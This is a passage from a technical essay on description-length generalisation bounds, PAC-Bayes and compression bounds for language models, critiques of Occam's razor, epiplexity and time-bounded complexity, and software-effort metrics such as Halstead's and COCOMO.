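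But a learner chooses its rule after seeing the data, and if there are enough rules, some bad ones will fit by chance. We need a guarantee that covers all the rules at once. Before seeing the data, we fix a prefix-free code in which rule h has a codeword of L bits. If we accept a total failure probability of δ, we can allow each rule a share of δ2<sup>−L</sup>. Setting e<sup>−2nt²</sup> equal to this share and solving for t gives the margin for that rule.

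The probability that at least one rule breaks its margin is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, which is called the union bound. By the Kraft inequality, this sum is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule satisfies

$$\text{test error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{L \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

This is the finite-hypothesis bound. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) combines it with the Solomonoff prior, so L becomes the Kolmogorov complexity of the rule.

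With L = 8,000 bits, n = 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the gap between training and test error is at most about 0.24. A classifier with a training error of 5% would then have a test error of at most 29%. Lowering δ to one in a million barely changes this limit, but shortening the description to 800 bits reduces it to 0.075. Above about 144,000 bits, or 2.9 bits per example, the limit on the test error exceeds 100%, and researchers call such a bound vacuous.

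For addition modulo 113, Nanda and colleagues used about 3,830 training pairs. The 72-bit expression `(a+b)%113` fits all of them, so with 99% confidence its error over the whole table is at most 8.4%. The compressed weights of such a network would take at least 160,000 bits, which gives a bound of about 380%. The network nevertheless makes no errors, so a long description is not evidence that a model will do badly. The bound depends only on a rule's predictions, so anyone who works out that the network computes `(a+b)%113` can use the 72-bit description instead.

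A test set is the better tool for simply measuring how good a model is. With 10,000 fresh examples, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 1.5 percentage points at the same confidence, however long the model's description is. Bounds based on description length are more useful for explaining why a model that fits its training data also works on new data.

### Replacing the length with a KL divergence

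PAC-Bayes bounds apply the same idea to noisy weights. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", because the guarantee allows a small chance of failure and a small error. With P and Q again as the prior and the posterior for the weights, a standard version is

$$\text{average test error} \le \text{average training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\ln 2 + \ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{2n}}$$

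where both averages are over networks drawn from Q. If Q contains only one network, the KL divergence is log<sub>2</sub>(1/P), which is the length of that network's codeword, and the bound is almost the same as before. If the network tolerates a lot of noise, the KL divergence can be far smaller than the length of any single set of weights, for the reason that bits-back coding explains. A network with 200,000 weights could match the 8,000 bits in the example if its weights averaged 0.04 bits each. However, the guarantee would cover the average noisy network, and the trained network without noise might do better or worse.

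### Bounds for language models

A model with a billion weights takes four billion bits at 4 bits per weight, so a useful bound needs a huge amount of data or a much shorter code. Language models also break two assumptions of the simple bound, because neighbouring tokens aren't independent and the loss on a token has no upper limit. Qiu and colleagues use a version for tokens that smooths the model's predictions to limit the loss. Its main penalty is

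$$C \ln V + (\Sigma + \sqrt{2})\sqrt{C}$$

where C is roughly L ln 2 divided by the number of training tokens, V is the number of different tokens, and Σ measures how much the loss varies. Suppose there are 20 training tokens per weight, a common recommendation for making good use of computing power, and V is 50,257, as for GPT-2. Even without Σ, a code with 4 bits per weight then gives a penalty of about 2.9 bits per token. One bit per weight gives about 0.9.

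The requential code used around one bit per weight for such models. Qiu and colleagues obtained tighter bounds with it than with an idealised 4-bit code that they assumed would not harm the model's performance. Except among the smallest models, larger models needed fewer bits per weight, so the bound on the generalisation gap shrank. If that trend continued indefinitely, the bound would approach zero.

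They also trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. The bound was best after about one pass and then got worse, which they interpret as predicting overfitting. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between model sizes, because the requential code never gets shorter during training, so the penalty would grow with repetition even without overfitting.

The easiest way to shorten the description is to start from a model that the receiver already has, so that only the change to the weights counts towards L. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied language models that had received further training on tasks with automatically checked answers, such as mathematics and programming. They trained a large update by reinforcement learning, trained a second copy of the model to imitate the result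 by adjusting very few values, and rounded those values. The bound depends on this small update and not on how it was found, so the large update adds nothing to L.

For example, an update of 100 bits with 10,000 training prompts gives a margin of about 6.5 percentage points, if the researchers sample many answers to each prompt. In four domains, Zhu and colleagues could guarantee an accuracy within 6 to 11% of the measured accuracy and 9 to 51% above the original model's. The compressed models kept 84 to 97% of the accuracy that ordinary fine-tuning reached. The guarantee holds only if the original model is independent of the training prompts. If its developers had already trained it on some of those problems, the code would not have been fixed before the data.

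*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bounds a model's loss using the number of features active inside the model rather than the number of weights. With a calibration set of 200,000, the bound on GPT-2 Small's loss is 14.84 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing and a measured loss of 7.37. With a set of 32,000, the bound is 20.11, which is vacuous because random guessing does better. For the larger Gemma-2B, the bound is 13.60 with the larger set and 15.42 with the smaller one, both below the 17.97 bits for random guessing.

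*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) applies the theory to prompts that a program has optimised on a few examples. If the prior gives every string of tokens equal probability, even a 20-token prompt from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes 312 bits, which is too many for a useful bound with 100 examples. A prior under which likely prompts took 80 bits would limit the gap between performance on the examples and on new data to about 0.55.

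### Regret in trained image networks

Researchers can calculate the regret of the prequential code from training runs, which makes it a convenient choice for L. However, the receiver needs the training images to decode the labels, so the code depends on part of the data. Yang and colleagues deal with this by randomly splitting a fixed pool of labelled examples into m for training and n for testing, and adding the bits needed to specify the split.

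Yang and colleagues' theorem that the expected regret is at least the expected length of the weights has a condition. The network must give the true training labels at least as high a probability as they would have for someone who knew only the inputs, the training procedure and the final weights. An underfitted network fails this condition, and so can a network whose weights reveal nearly all its labels. Yang and colleagues expect many sets of labels to lead to the same weights, but that seems doubtful at 32 bits per weight, because changing one label would usually change at least one weight slightly. Even when the condition fails, the inequality is off by at most the final training loss in bits, which is tiny for a network that fits its labels almost perfectly.

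The step from regret to test error has a more serious problem. Consider a network that gets every training example right and every test example wrong. A random split puts all n errors in the test set with probability

$$1 \Big/ \binom{m+n}{n}$$

For repeatable training, the theorem rules out an outcome only if its probability is below this number multiplied by δ/2 and by a second factor, which is at most one and falls as the regret rises. The theorem therefore never rules out a test error of 100%, even when the regret is zero. Allowing some training errors doesn't help. The bits needed to specify the split make the bound vacuous for every network, and Yang and colleagues report no numerical value for it.

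In their experiments, they trained 540 networks on subsets of 15,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, varying the depth, batch size, weight decay, random seed and subset. They then correlated the regret with the gap between test and training performance, and compared the results with the correlations that earlier researchers had reported for other measures on the same grid of settings. A correlation of 1 would mean the points lie exactly on a rising line.

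| Measure | Correlation with the gap in loss | Correlation with the gap in error |
|---|---|---|
| Prequential regret | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Information in the weights and internal representations | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Information in the weights alone | 0.25 | 0.08 |

These figures include only networks with a training accuracy above 85%. Correlations were also above 0.9 for 99 networks on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Of those networks, 87 were the same 34-layer network with different amounts of weight decay or dropout (randomly switching off units during training).

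The regret predicts the gap well partly because it includes a test score, the loss on each block of labels before the network has trained on that block. In the CIFAR-10 runs, the network that encoded the last block, about 12% of the labels, had trained on the other 88%. A network that does badly on new photographs after training on 13,000 examples will usually do badly after 15,000 too. The regret and the gap in loss also both subtract the final training loss, so differences in that loss move them in the same direction.

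We would therefore expect a high correlation whether or not short descriptions cause good generalisation. Better evidence that they do would come from a length that researchers can measure without unseen labels, such as the size of the compressed weights. The experiments support using the regret to rank training settings by how much they overfit, at least for networks of this type on small photographs, but not to pick the best network. A network that hardly fits its training data can have a small generalisation gap and still be nearly useless. Three of the CIFAR-100 networks had negative regret and training accuracies below 25%.

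### Rare rather than simple

Cosma Shalizi (2010), in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, accepts the finite-hypothesis bound but rejects the common reading of it as a proof of Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are preferable. The proof works because there are few short strings of bits, so a learner that finds a good rule with a short codeword has searched a small set. Any other small set would work as well, provided somebody chose it before seeing the data.

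In his example, he numbers all possible rules and keeps only those whose number is m to the power m<sup>m</sup>, where m is a prime no larger than the number of examples. With 50,000 examples there are 5,133 such primes, so 13 bits are enough to identify a rule, and the gap is at most 1.2 percentage points with 99% confidence. Most of these rules are enormous when written out. For m = 7, the number alone has about 2.3 million binary digits.

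These rules aren't complex in Kolmogorov's sense, however, because a short program can calculate 7 to the power 7<sup>7</sup>, look up the rule with that number and run it. If a short program can decode the agreed code, every rule with a short codeword has low Kolmogorov complexity. To get rules that are both few and complex, we need a list with no short description, such as 5,000 tables of answers drawn at random. The bound also holds for that list, so Shalizi's point about the proof is still valid.

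But a random list would be useless for learning. Each table agrees with addition modulo 113 on about one pair in 113, so even the best of 5,000 would get roughly 98% of the training pairs wrong. The bound would guarantee only that this table's test error was not much higher than 98%. The guarantee is useful only if some rule with a short codeword also fits the data, and the theorem gives no reason to expect such a rule.

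Shalizi also objects that Occam's razor is about finding the truth, and that a model known to be false can predict better than the true one when data are scarce. An argument for the razor would have to explain why choosing the simplest theory leads to the truth more reliably than, say, choosing the one written with the fewest letter e's, and the bound doesn't explain this.

### The anti-Occam algorithm

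Daniel Herrmann's *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020) makes a related argument against a 1987 theorem by Anselm Blumer and three colleagues. The theorem concerns Occam algorithms, which find a rule that fits all the examples and whose description grows more slowly than the number of examples. The description length per example therefore falls towards zero as data accumulate, and so does the upper bound on the rule's error. Herrmann proves a very similar theorem for an algorithm that uses an equally large set of the most complex rules. He argues that if the original theorem justified preferring simple rules, his version would justify preferring complex ones.

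Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that the anti-Occam algorithm is often undefined, because in most languages one can lengthen a description forever without changing the rule. Each rule then has a shortest description but no longest one. Shalizi thinks this is unfair to Herrmann, whose algorithm is well defined once somebody fixes a suitable way of writing the rules. The original Occam algorithms also depend on that choice.

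The stronger part of the reply is about whether the small set contains a good rule. An Occam algorithm can start with the shortest descriptions and allow longer ones until something fits. If the true rule can be described in 72 bits, the search will include it by the time it reaches that length, even if nobody knows anything else about the rule beforehand. Someone who uses a different small set needs a reason to think it contains the true rule or one close to it. Herrmann assumes that the rules in the class are similar enough for this not to matter, which Keinath-Esmail and Louis regard as a substantial assumption about the problem.

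Herrmann also complained that the theorem runs in only one direction, from short descriptions to learning. A partial converse, known since 1990, covers classes in which any rule combined with a list of exceptions is still in the class. For such a class, a learner can find an approximately correct rule and list the training examples that the rule gets wrong. If there are few exceptions, the rule plus the list is a short description that fits all the training data. So if such a class can be learned efficiently, an Occam algorithm can do it. *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (2023) removed a limitation of the original proof, in which the length of the description depended on the permitted failure probability.

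None of this makes short rules more likely to be true, and Keinath-Esmail and Louis agree with Herrmann on that. They defend simplicity as a practical way to organise a search when little is known about the answer. But the shortest form of a rule isn't always the easiest to find. For example, some logical functions can be written compactly as at most k alternatives joined by "or", but finding such a formula that fits the data can be computationally intractable. An efficient algorithm can learn the same functions by writing them as conditions joined by "and".

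### Why short programs often fit

In *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (2024), Tom Sterkenburg defends a limited version of Occam's razor. A simpler class of hypotheses is a better means of learning because it has better guarantees, but these only concern how close the learned rule comes to the best rule in the class. Prior knowledge is therefore needed to avoid a class so small that it contains no good rule. The argument supports choosing a small class, but not preferring simple rules within it.

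Goldblum and colleagues prove that a classifier with a short description will almost never fit a large set of random labels much better than chance. But Blier and Ollivier's prequential code saved more than 120,000 bits on the real labels of CIFAR-10, and fewer than one in 2<sup>120,000</sup> random sets of labels would compress that far under a fixed code. The datasets people care about therefore contain regularities that fairly short programs can describe, and a prior that favours such programs has a good chance of including a rule that fits.

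This is a good reason to use simplicity in machine learning, but it comes from experience with real data, not from the bound. It also isn't specific to Kolmogorov complexity. The original model in Zhu and colleagues' experiments has billions of bits of weights, and a small update gets a short codeword only because the receiver already has that model. The complete program, which includes the original model, is long. The guarantee is still close to the measured accuracy because the original model has learned so much that fitting the new task takes only a few more bits.

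## Description length when computing time is limited

A program that retrains a large model can be much shorter than one that stores its weights. AlphaZero, which learned board games without any human games, is an extreme case. Finzi and colleagues put the rules of chess at a few hundred bytes, and the learning algorithm is also a short program. Together with a seed for the random numbers, they reproduce the trained network if the computer repeats the run exactly. The Kolmogorov complexity of the weights, K, is therefore small, even though the network has tens of millions of weights, which take up megabytes. Producing them took thousands of hours on TPUs (Google's machine-learning chips), and they contain knowledge of openings and tactics that nobody could read directly from the rules.

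K gives this verdict because it counts the length of a program and ignores how long the program runs. For the same reason, a procedure f can hardly add to the complexity of its input x:

$$K(f(x)) \le K(x) + K(f) + c$$

Here x is the rules of chess and f is the training. With unlimited time, a player wouldn't need the network, because minimax, which follows every possible line of play to the end and picks the best move, is also a short program and plays perfectly. But its running time grows exponentially with the size of the board, so a player with a few minutes per move is much better off with the network.

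### Adding the running time

Leonid Levin proposed adding the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program:

$$Kt(x) = \min\{\,|p| + \log_2 t : U(p) \text{ prints } x \text{ within } t \text{ steps}\,\}$$

Each doubling of the running time adds one bit. Unlike K, this measure is computable. Once a search has found a program with a total of 1,000 bits, it can stop any other program after 2<sup>1000</sup> steps, so it doesn't have to wait for programs that might never halt.

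But the penalty is far too small to change the conclusion about AlphaZero. A training run of 10<sup>21</sup> steps adds only 70 bits. Even 10<sup>50</sup> steps, which no computer could carry out, would add 166 bits.

Charles Bennett's logical depth, from 1988, measures only computing time, as the number of steps that a nearly shortest program takes to print the object. A million zeros are shallow, because a short program prints them quickly. A million coin tosses are shallow too, because their shortest program contains the tosses and copies them out. AlphaZero's weights are deep, unless some program about as long as the training program produces them much faster.

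Depth measures how much work it took to produce an object, but not how much there is to learn from it. Suppose a short program starts with a million zeros and encrypts the whole string a trillion times. If there is no shortcut, the result is very deep, but anyone who sees only the digits will find no pattern in them. Depth also can't be computed in general, because it depends on the shortest program.

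### Separating structure from chance

Moshe Koppel's sophistication, also from 1988, counts only the structured part of an object. One version describes a string x by first giving a set S that contains it, then picking x out of the set:

$$\text{soph}(x) = \min_S\{\,K(S) : K(x \mid S) > \log_2 |S| - c\,\}$$

The condition means that x is a typical member of S, so no description can pick it out of S that is much shorter than its position in a list of the members. For Grünwald's string of 10,000 digits, S can be the set of all strings of that length with the same number of 1s. Describing this set takes few bits. Picking out the string takes about 7,200 bits, which sophistication does not count. A string of coin tosses has low sophistication because S can be the set of all strings of the same length, and so does a repeating pattern, because S can contain just that one string.

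A set with one member also works for AlphaZero's weights, and the short training program describes that set. The weights therefore have low sophistication as well as low K. Finzi and colleagues add that Chaitin's limit on proofs also applies to sophistication, so no formal system can prove that any particular string has a sophistication above a certain value, which is often only a few thousand bits.

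Adding a time limit to sophistication makes the measure useless. In Koppel's version, the structured part of a string x is a program p that prints x when given some data d, and p must stop for every possible d. This requirement rules out a universal interpreter, which could otherwise serve as p for every string because all the content could go into d. With a time limit, however, the interpreter can be made to print 0 and stop when the time runs out. It then always stops, so it qualifies as p for every string, and every string has the same tiny sophistication.

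### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring the program to calculate probabilities. Let X be random data, usually a whole dataset from some source. A program P qualifies if, within a time limit T, it can draw random samples and can also calculate the probability P(x) of any given x. The interpreter could produce samples by running random programs, but to calculate P(x) it would have to find all the programs that print x, which takes far too long. Among the programs that qualify, P* is the one that minimises

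$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

where E is the average over possible datasets. This is a two-part code with a time limit. The two parts of the minimum are

$$S_T(X) = |P^*| \qquad \text{and} \qquad H_T(X) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P^*(X)}\right]$$

The epiplexity S measures structure, and the time-bounded entropy H measures what remains unpredictable. For n coin tosses, S is a small constant and H is about n bits. For a string that alternates between 0 and 1, both are small.

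To apply this to AlphaZero, let X be a collection of chess positions with a strong move for each. If the program has one second per position, it must contain something like the trained network to predict the moves well, so S is large. With thousands of TPU hours, a short program can train the network first, and S falls to roughly the length of that program. Whether AlphaZero's knowledge counts as simple therefore depends on how much computing the program can do. Finzi and colleagues make a similar argument but report no measurement for AlphaZero.

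*Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies the same reasoning to simulated market crises. A risk model given only the simulated prices has to learn how a crisis develops. If it also receives the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the prices can fall sharply.

### Pseudorandom digits

A pseudorandom generator turns a short random seed into a much longer string that no fast program can reliably tell apart from coin tosses. "Fast" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. Let G be a generator that turns k random bits, U<sub>k</sub>, into n bits, and let ε(k) be the largest advantage that any fast test has in telling its output from coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues prove that

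$$n - 2 - n\varepsilon(k) < H_{\text{poly}}(G(U_k)) \le n + c$$

$$S_{\text{poly}}(G(U_k)) \le c + n\varepsilon(k)$$

Since ε(k) is tiny for long seeds, the output counts as almost n bits of randomness with almost no structure. For a 256-bit seed and a million-bit output, the generator and seed together form a short, fast program for the output, so K and Levin's measure are both 256 bits plus a little for the generator. The time-bounded entropy is about a million bits, because its program has to work for every seed and can't recover the right one from the output within the time limit.

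The proof turns a good predictor into a test that distinguishes the generator's output from coin tosses. Suppose that a fast program P could encode the generator's output in noticeably fewer than n bits on average. A string passes the test if P gives it a probability of at least 2<sup>−(n−t)</sup>. Probabilities add up to one, so at most 2<sup>n−t</sup> strings can pass, and coin tosses pass with a probability of at most 2<sup>−t</sup>. For some t, the generator's output would pass more often than coin tosses, which the definition of the generator rules out for a fast test. So H must be close to n. A program that gives every string equal probability has a total of n + c bits, and H accounts for nearly all of them, so S must be close to zero.

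All this assumes that pseudorandom generators exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. Under essentially the same assumption, Finzi and colleagues also show that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as log n, where n is the number of bits of data. For a trillion bits, log<sub>2</sub> n is only about 40, so the claim that real datasets contain millions or billions of bits of structure relies on experiments.

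### Three rules for a row of cells

Searching all programs is impossible, so researchers estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. They measure a network's description length from its prequential regret or with a requential code. They look for the model size and amount of training that give the shortest total description within a computing budget.

Finzi and colleagues first tried this on elementary cellular automata. These are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight combinations of values, so there are 256 possible rules, each identified by an 8-bit number. The researchers took rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained transformers of many sizes to predict the final row from the first. They estimated S and H for 100 million cells of output.

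| Rule | How training went | Epiplexity S | Entropy H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | the loss fell quickly to its minimum | low | low |
| 30 | the loss did not fall | low | high |
| 54 | the loss kept falling slowly | high | medium |

The cellular automaton rules 15, 30 and 54 have nearly the same Kolmogorov complexity, because one program can simulate all three and each rule number takes 8 bits. Rule 15 replaces each cell with the opposite of its left neighbour, so 48 steps on a row with joined ends move the whole row 48 places. Rule 30 produces apparent chaos, while rule 54 produces moving patterns whose collisions a network can partly learn to predict.

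By the definition of epiplexity, however, that simulation program should have been selected for all three rules. It needs about 4.8 billion cell updates to produce all the output. The smallest transformer in the experiment has about 3,000 weights in its single block, so it needs roughly 600 billion operations to process the same output once. The simulation is short, fast enough and always right, so S is tiny and H is practically zero for every rule. The table therefore shows what transformers learned when they had to predict the final row directly. Finzi and colleagues list the fixed architecture as a source of error and expect it to matter little in most cases, but in this experiment it accounts for the whole difference between rules 30 and 54.

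Another of their experiments shows that the format of the prediction task matters. Some transformers had to predict the final row after 64 steps of rule 54 directly, while others first predicted every fourth row. With little computing power, direct prediction gave the shorter total description length, and its epiplexity rose as the budget grew and the networks learned more patterns. Above a certain budget, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better and their estimated epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because they had learned to simulate the rule. Predicting only one, three or seven intermediate rows gave no such advantage.

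### When prediction is harder than generation

A good predictor can be more complicated than the source of its data, because it may have to infer things that the source did not. A mystery writer can choose the murderer first and then invent the clues, but a reader who wants to predict the name has to work it out. Finzi and colleagues built a simple version of this problem with sequences of eight symbols. A random table gives the probability of each symbol following each other symbol, and the network is given only part of the table before it predicts the sequence. It has to use that part and infer the rest from the symbols so far, which the program that generated the sequences did not have to do. Estimated epiplexity was higher when part of the table was hidden than when all or none of it was.

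The order of the data can matter for a similar reason. With unlimited time, the complexity of two items together is the same whichever comes first, apart from a small error. With limited time it can differ, because a computer can multiply two large primes quickly, but recovering them from the product seems to take far too long.

Finzi and colleagues used chess games from the website Lichess to test the effect of data order. One set of transformers read the moves of each game followed by the final board, and the other read the board first. Guessing the moves from the board is harder than working out the board from the moves, which is routine. The models had between 1 million and 160 million weights, and the estimates were for 5 billion tokens of one character each. Given enough computing power, both S and H were higher with the board first, but the difference disappeared when computing power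 was low.

Finzi and colleagues then trained a 10-million-weight model of each kind on 50,000 examples of two new tasks. The two models did equally well on difficult chess puzzles, but the board-first model was clearly more accurate at judging which side was ahead and by how much. They attribute this to a richer internal representation of the board. A simpler explanation is that each example in the judging task is a board followed by an answer, and only the board-first model had already been trained to predict what comes after a board.

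### Text, images and video

People have found that models trained on text transfer to many other tasks, from controlling robots to forecasting, while models trained on images transfer less broadly. Finzi and colleagues compared 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small greyscale photographs, with a budget of 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations. Text had the most epiplexity and the photographs had the least. The photographs had the most information in total, but over 99% of it was random detail in the pixels. Epiplexity was only a tiny part of the total information in all three datasets.

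For larger datasets they used scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the losses of many earlier models. If the part of the loss that depends on the number of training tokens D is (D<sub>0</sub>/D)<sup>β</sup>, then for a dataset of N tokens the prequential estimate approaches

$$S_\infty = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\, D_0^{\,\beta}\, N^{1-\beta}$$

as the transformers and the computing budget grow. Their fitted constants give the following results for a trillion tokens.

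| Data | Epiplexity, billion bits | Entropy, billion bits |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 90 | 2,660 |
| Images of 32 × 32 pixels | 5 | 3,330 |
| The same size of image, compressed into learned codes | 14 | 4,800 |
| Video, compressed into learned codes | 7 | 1,660 |

By these figures, a model learns about 18 times as much per token of text as per pixel. But a text token, which is a piece of a word, is a very different unit from a pixel, and recoding the images nearly tripled their epiplexity per token.

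The estimate also rises when the learner is worse. If a poorly tuned training procedure needed twice as many tokens to reach every loss, D<sub>0</sub> would double and the estimate for text would rise by about 22%, even though the text was the same. Researchers therefore have to tune each model carefully before comparing datasets, and a better architecture might still change the result.

### Choosing training data

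If epiplexity measures how much reusable structure a model can learn, developers could use it to choose training data. Finzi and colleagues found that an existing selection method, ADO, happened to choose data with higher epiplexity than ordinary sampling did, and that the model trained on that data did better on other tasks.

Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, call the link between epiplexity and performance on new kinds of data "largely untested". They trained a separate 124-million-weight model on each of five sources, including Wikipedia, GitHub and general web pages, and tested each model on seven tasks without further training. The correlation between epiplexity and average accuracy was 0.88, with a p-value of 0.05. This evidence is weak because there were only five data points and some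 sources may resemble the test questions more than others.

Su and colleagues then built EpiSelect, which repeatedly predicts which sources will add the most epiplexity and samples more from them. For 124-million-weight models, EpiSelect's average accuracy on ten tasks was 39.5%, compared with 39.4% for ADO and 38.7% for ordinary sampling. For 1.3-billion-weight models, the averages were 43.3%, 42.8% and 42.2%. The difference between EpiSelect and ADO is within the noise for the smaller models. They also found that training only on the web pages in The Pile, a popular collection for comparing such methods, beat ADO, so they ran the comparison on a more balanced collection.

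Additional structure isn't always useful. In *Compositional Objectives*, Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian (2026) studied a quick substitute for epiplexity that other researchers had proposed for training image models. They prove that two sets of image features can get the same score even though one allows perfect classification and the other is no better than guessing. Finzi and colleagues also warn that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee good results on any particular task.

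Two other papers consider the resources used in learning, which epiplexity does not measure. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) describes epiplexity as a static measure of how much structure is available, regardless of how learning happens, and presents its own study of the irreversible losses in acquiring that structure as complementary. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) proposes measuring the structure learned per joule of energy. It uses "epiplexity" both for the time-limited description length and for the information that a system's internal state carries about its environment, so figures reported as epiplexity may not be comparable.

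Epiplexity is the length of the model with the shortest two-part code, so it is a property of the dataset and the time limit. It is the wrong number to minimise when choosing between models of the same data, because a model that ignores the data has a very short description. A developer may want high epiplexity when choosing data, but would normally prefer the shorter of two equally accurate models.

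A training-based estimate of the winning model's description length can be far too high. For the hypothetical learner of addition modulo 113, the prequential estimate of the table's epiplexity would be the learner's regret. That regret is more than 400 times the length of `(a+b)%113`, an expression that computes every answer almost instantly.

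## Developer effort: labour, code and design choices

A programmer who knows the rule can type `(a+b)%113` in a few seconds. One who starts from a file of trained weights has to work out how to run the network, list its answers and recognise the pattern in them before writing the same 72-bit expression. Description length is a property of the finished expression, whereas developer effort depends on what people knew at the start and everything they tried along the way. A long program can also be easy to write if most of the work is routine, as when a payroll program copies thousands of rules from the tax code.

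### Short to specify, hard to find

"Complex" can mean "difficult" or "needs a lot of information to specify", and people who don't say which they mean can argue for a long time. In one online dispute, a participant using the second meaning claimed that no simple problem has a complex solution, because specifying a problem also specifies its solution.

If a short program can check whether a proposed solution is correct, a slightly longer program can go through all strings in order, check each one, and print the first that passes. The Kolmogorov complexity of that solution is therefore at most the length of the checker plus a constant.

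Some solutions to a simple equation can still be complex. The equation sin x = 0 holds for every whole-number multiple of π, and most million-digit multipliers take over three million bits to write down. But x = 0 is also a solution, and in general, if solutions exist and a short program can check them, at least one is simple. The four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to keep neighbouring regions distinct on any flat map, takes one sentence to state, but its known proofs are very long. It still has a proof with low Kolmogorov complexity, because a program needs only a proof checker, the statement and a search loop to print one.

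The claim leaves out the time the search takes. If the shortest proof has a million bits, the loop may have to try about 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> strings, so knowing that the program exists doesn't help a mathematician. The claim also assumes that a short checker exists. "Print a string whose Kolmogorov complexity exceeds a million bits" is a short specification, but all its solutions are complex by definition, and no short program can recognise one. Nobody has a complete checker for "translate this novel well", and writing a decent one might take more work than translating the novel.

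### From tokens to seconds

In 1977, Maurice Halstead of Purdue University proposed calculating programming effort from the text of a program. His method divides the text into tokens. Operators are tokens that do something, such as `+`, and operands are what they act on, such as `a` or 113. A program with N tokens, of which η are different, has a volume of

$$V = N \log_2 \eta$$

Effort is the volume multiplied by a difficulty, for which lecture slides from Purdue University give the formula

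$$D = \frac{\eta_1}{2} \cdot \frac{N_2}{\eta_2}$$

where η<sub>1</sub> is the number of different operators, N<sub>2</sub> the total number of operands and η<sub>2</sub> the number of different operands. Dividing the effort by 18 gives a time in seconds. Here are the results for modular addition, written with and without the remainder operation, if a pair of brackets counts as one operator.

| | `(a+b)%113` | `a+b-113*(a+b>112)` |
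|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 6 | 12 |
| Different tokens | 6 | 9 |
| Volume | 15.5 bits | 38.0 bits |
| Difficulty | 1.5 | 3.75 |
| Effort | 23.3 | 142.6 |
| Time | 1.3 seconds | 7.9 seconds |

Volume is a kind of description length. Flater (2018), in *'Software Science' revisited*, calls it the length of a binary encoding of the program, with log<sub>2</sub> η bits for each token. The volume of `(a+b)%113` is far below 72 bits because the receiver already has a list of exactly the six tokens in the program, which nobody could have written without seeing the program first.

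The step from bits to effort has much less support. Halstead supposed that a programmer picks each token by something like a binary search through the vocabulary, and that each comparison takes more mental operations in a more difficult program. Flater cites a finding that cognitive psychology does not support this model. Halstead set the supposed rate of mental operations at 18 per second because that value fitted a sample of twelve machine-language programs.

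The difficulty formula is itself a substitute for Halstead's original definition, which compares the volume with an ideal volume that depends on how many inputs and outputs the function needs. For `(a+b)%113`, the original definition gives an effort of 20.7 if the inputs are a and b, and 15.5 if 113 also counts as an input. Flater points out that Halstead gave no objective procedure for deciding such cases.

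All these figures describe a particular text, so the same function takes six times the effort in a language without `%`. They also leave out the work of deciding what to write. For the programmer who started from the trained weights, the 1.3 seconds would cover only the last step, writing the code.

Early studies seemed to confirm Halstead's theory, but later reviewers whom Flater cites found the experiments poorly designed. Kearney, Sedlmeyer and colleagues similarly found that early claims for the validity of software complexity measures in general had not held up. The Shape of Code's *Halstead's metrics and flat earthers are still with us* (2011) reports a reanalysis of Halstead's own data. Correcting some of the numbers changed the effort estimates considerably, but the number of faults still correlated strongly with various properties of the code. The post suggests that Halstead was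 lucky with this dataset. Program size could also explain much of such a correlation, since longer programs have more tokens and more places for faults.

### Estimating labour from lines of code

The Constructive Cost Model (COCOMO), which Barry Boehm published in 1981, uses size directly. Its basic formula for labour in person-months is

$$2.4 \times \text{KLOC}^{1.05}$$

where KLOC is the number of lines of code in thousands. A program of 10,000 lines takes about 27 person-months and one of 100,000 lines about 302, so ten times as much code takes slightly more than ten times the labour. These constants are for self-contained in-house software. The constants for embedded systems, 3.6 and 1.20, give 57 person-months for the 10,000-line program, so the estimate more than doubles with one judgement about what kind of software it is.

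Queen Mary University of London's *Key Software Metrics* explains that the simple COCOMO model is meant to give only an order-of-magnitude estimate of effort at an early stage. It also describes a basic problem with COCOMO. Managers have to predict a program's size before they can predict the effort, because the size isn't known until the program is finished.

For a single line of code, the COCOMO formula gives about 15 minutes, roughly 700 times Halstead's figure for `(a+b)%113`. COCOMO is meant for whole projects, including design and testing, so one line is far outside its range. But Halstead's figure is too low for a line in a real project, which somebody also has to test and fit into the rest of the program.

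### Design choices counted in bits

Developers also contribute by choosing among known options, and each choice has a description length. Picking one of eight learning rates takes 3 bits, and picking one of 100 million models takes about 26.6 bits.

Goldblum and colleagues use the larger number to argue that software could take over the choice of model. Suppose that a program tests all 100 million models on 20,000 validation examples, which none of them has trained on, and keeps the best. The finite-hypothesis bound limits how much worse the winner can be on new data. They put the gap below 3.4% with a probability above 99%, but the formula they print gives

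$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 10^8 + \ln 100}{2 \times 20{,}000}} \approx 0.024$$

or 2.4%. Leaving out the factor of 2 in the denominator gives 3.4%, which is probably where their figure comes from. The correct value makes their argument a little stronger.

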